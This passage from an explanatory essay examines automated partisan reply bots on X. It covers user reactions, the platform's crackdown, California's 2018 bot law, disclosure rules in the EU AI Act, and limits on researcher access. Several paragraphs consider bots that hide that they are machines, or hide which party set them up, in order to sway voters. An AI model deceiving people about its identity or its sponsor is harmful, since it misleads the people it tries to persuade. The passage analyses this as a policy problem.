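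Bier objects to the automation, so an honest label might not make a Republican bot that answers Dana by itself acceptable. Having a person approve each AI-written reply before it goes out might be acceptable, but it would be slower and more expensive. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a month after the removals, X began letting businesses build automated agents to answer customers. The company evidently accepts automated answers from chatbots that customers choose to open.

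Some users who responded to Bier were pleased. One wrote that automated replies bothered them "to no end", and another said they still saw plenty. People who respond to a product announcement are not a random sample, but their irritation suggests that a polite tone may not make an uninvited bot welcome. By mid-2026, many users had seen so many automated replies that they may have dismissed another one before reading its argument.

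Ngugi (2026), in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem*, reports that X's crackdown on bots has increasingly caught genuine users. A courteous Republican who writes in full sentences and often answers Democrats could look like a bot. If X suspends such people, or if Democrats start reporting them, the crackdown could reduce the human contact that the bots were supposed to supplement.

The law has mostly dealt with deception. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. A hidden bot arguing for school choice could fall under it just before a referendum on the subject, but might not at other times. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless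 this is obvious. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the Act also bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and that OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when someone is interacting with an automated system.

These disclosure rules cover whether an account is a machine, but generally not which party it argues for or who set it up, although political advertising rules may apply if a campaign pays for it. A bot could carry an accurate AI label and still hide which party it argues for, which is what most affects how Dana would take its argument. In the survey experiments described earlier, people resisted an AI more when they thought it favoured the other party, whereas a plain AI label made little difference.

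Platform restrictions also make it harder to study such bots. Askari and colleagues warned that changes to Twitter's data access after Elon Musk bought the company might prevent further experiments like theirs. Bär and colleagues still ran one in 2024, with people operating the accounts and checking every reply. Researchers would now probably need the platform's cooperation to send partisan AI replies to thousands of randomly chosen users and then record where those users posted for a month.
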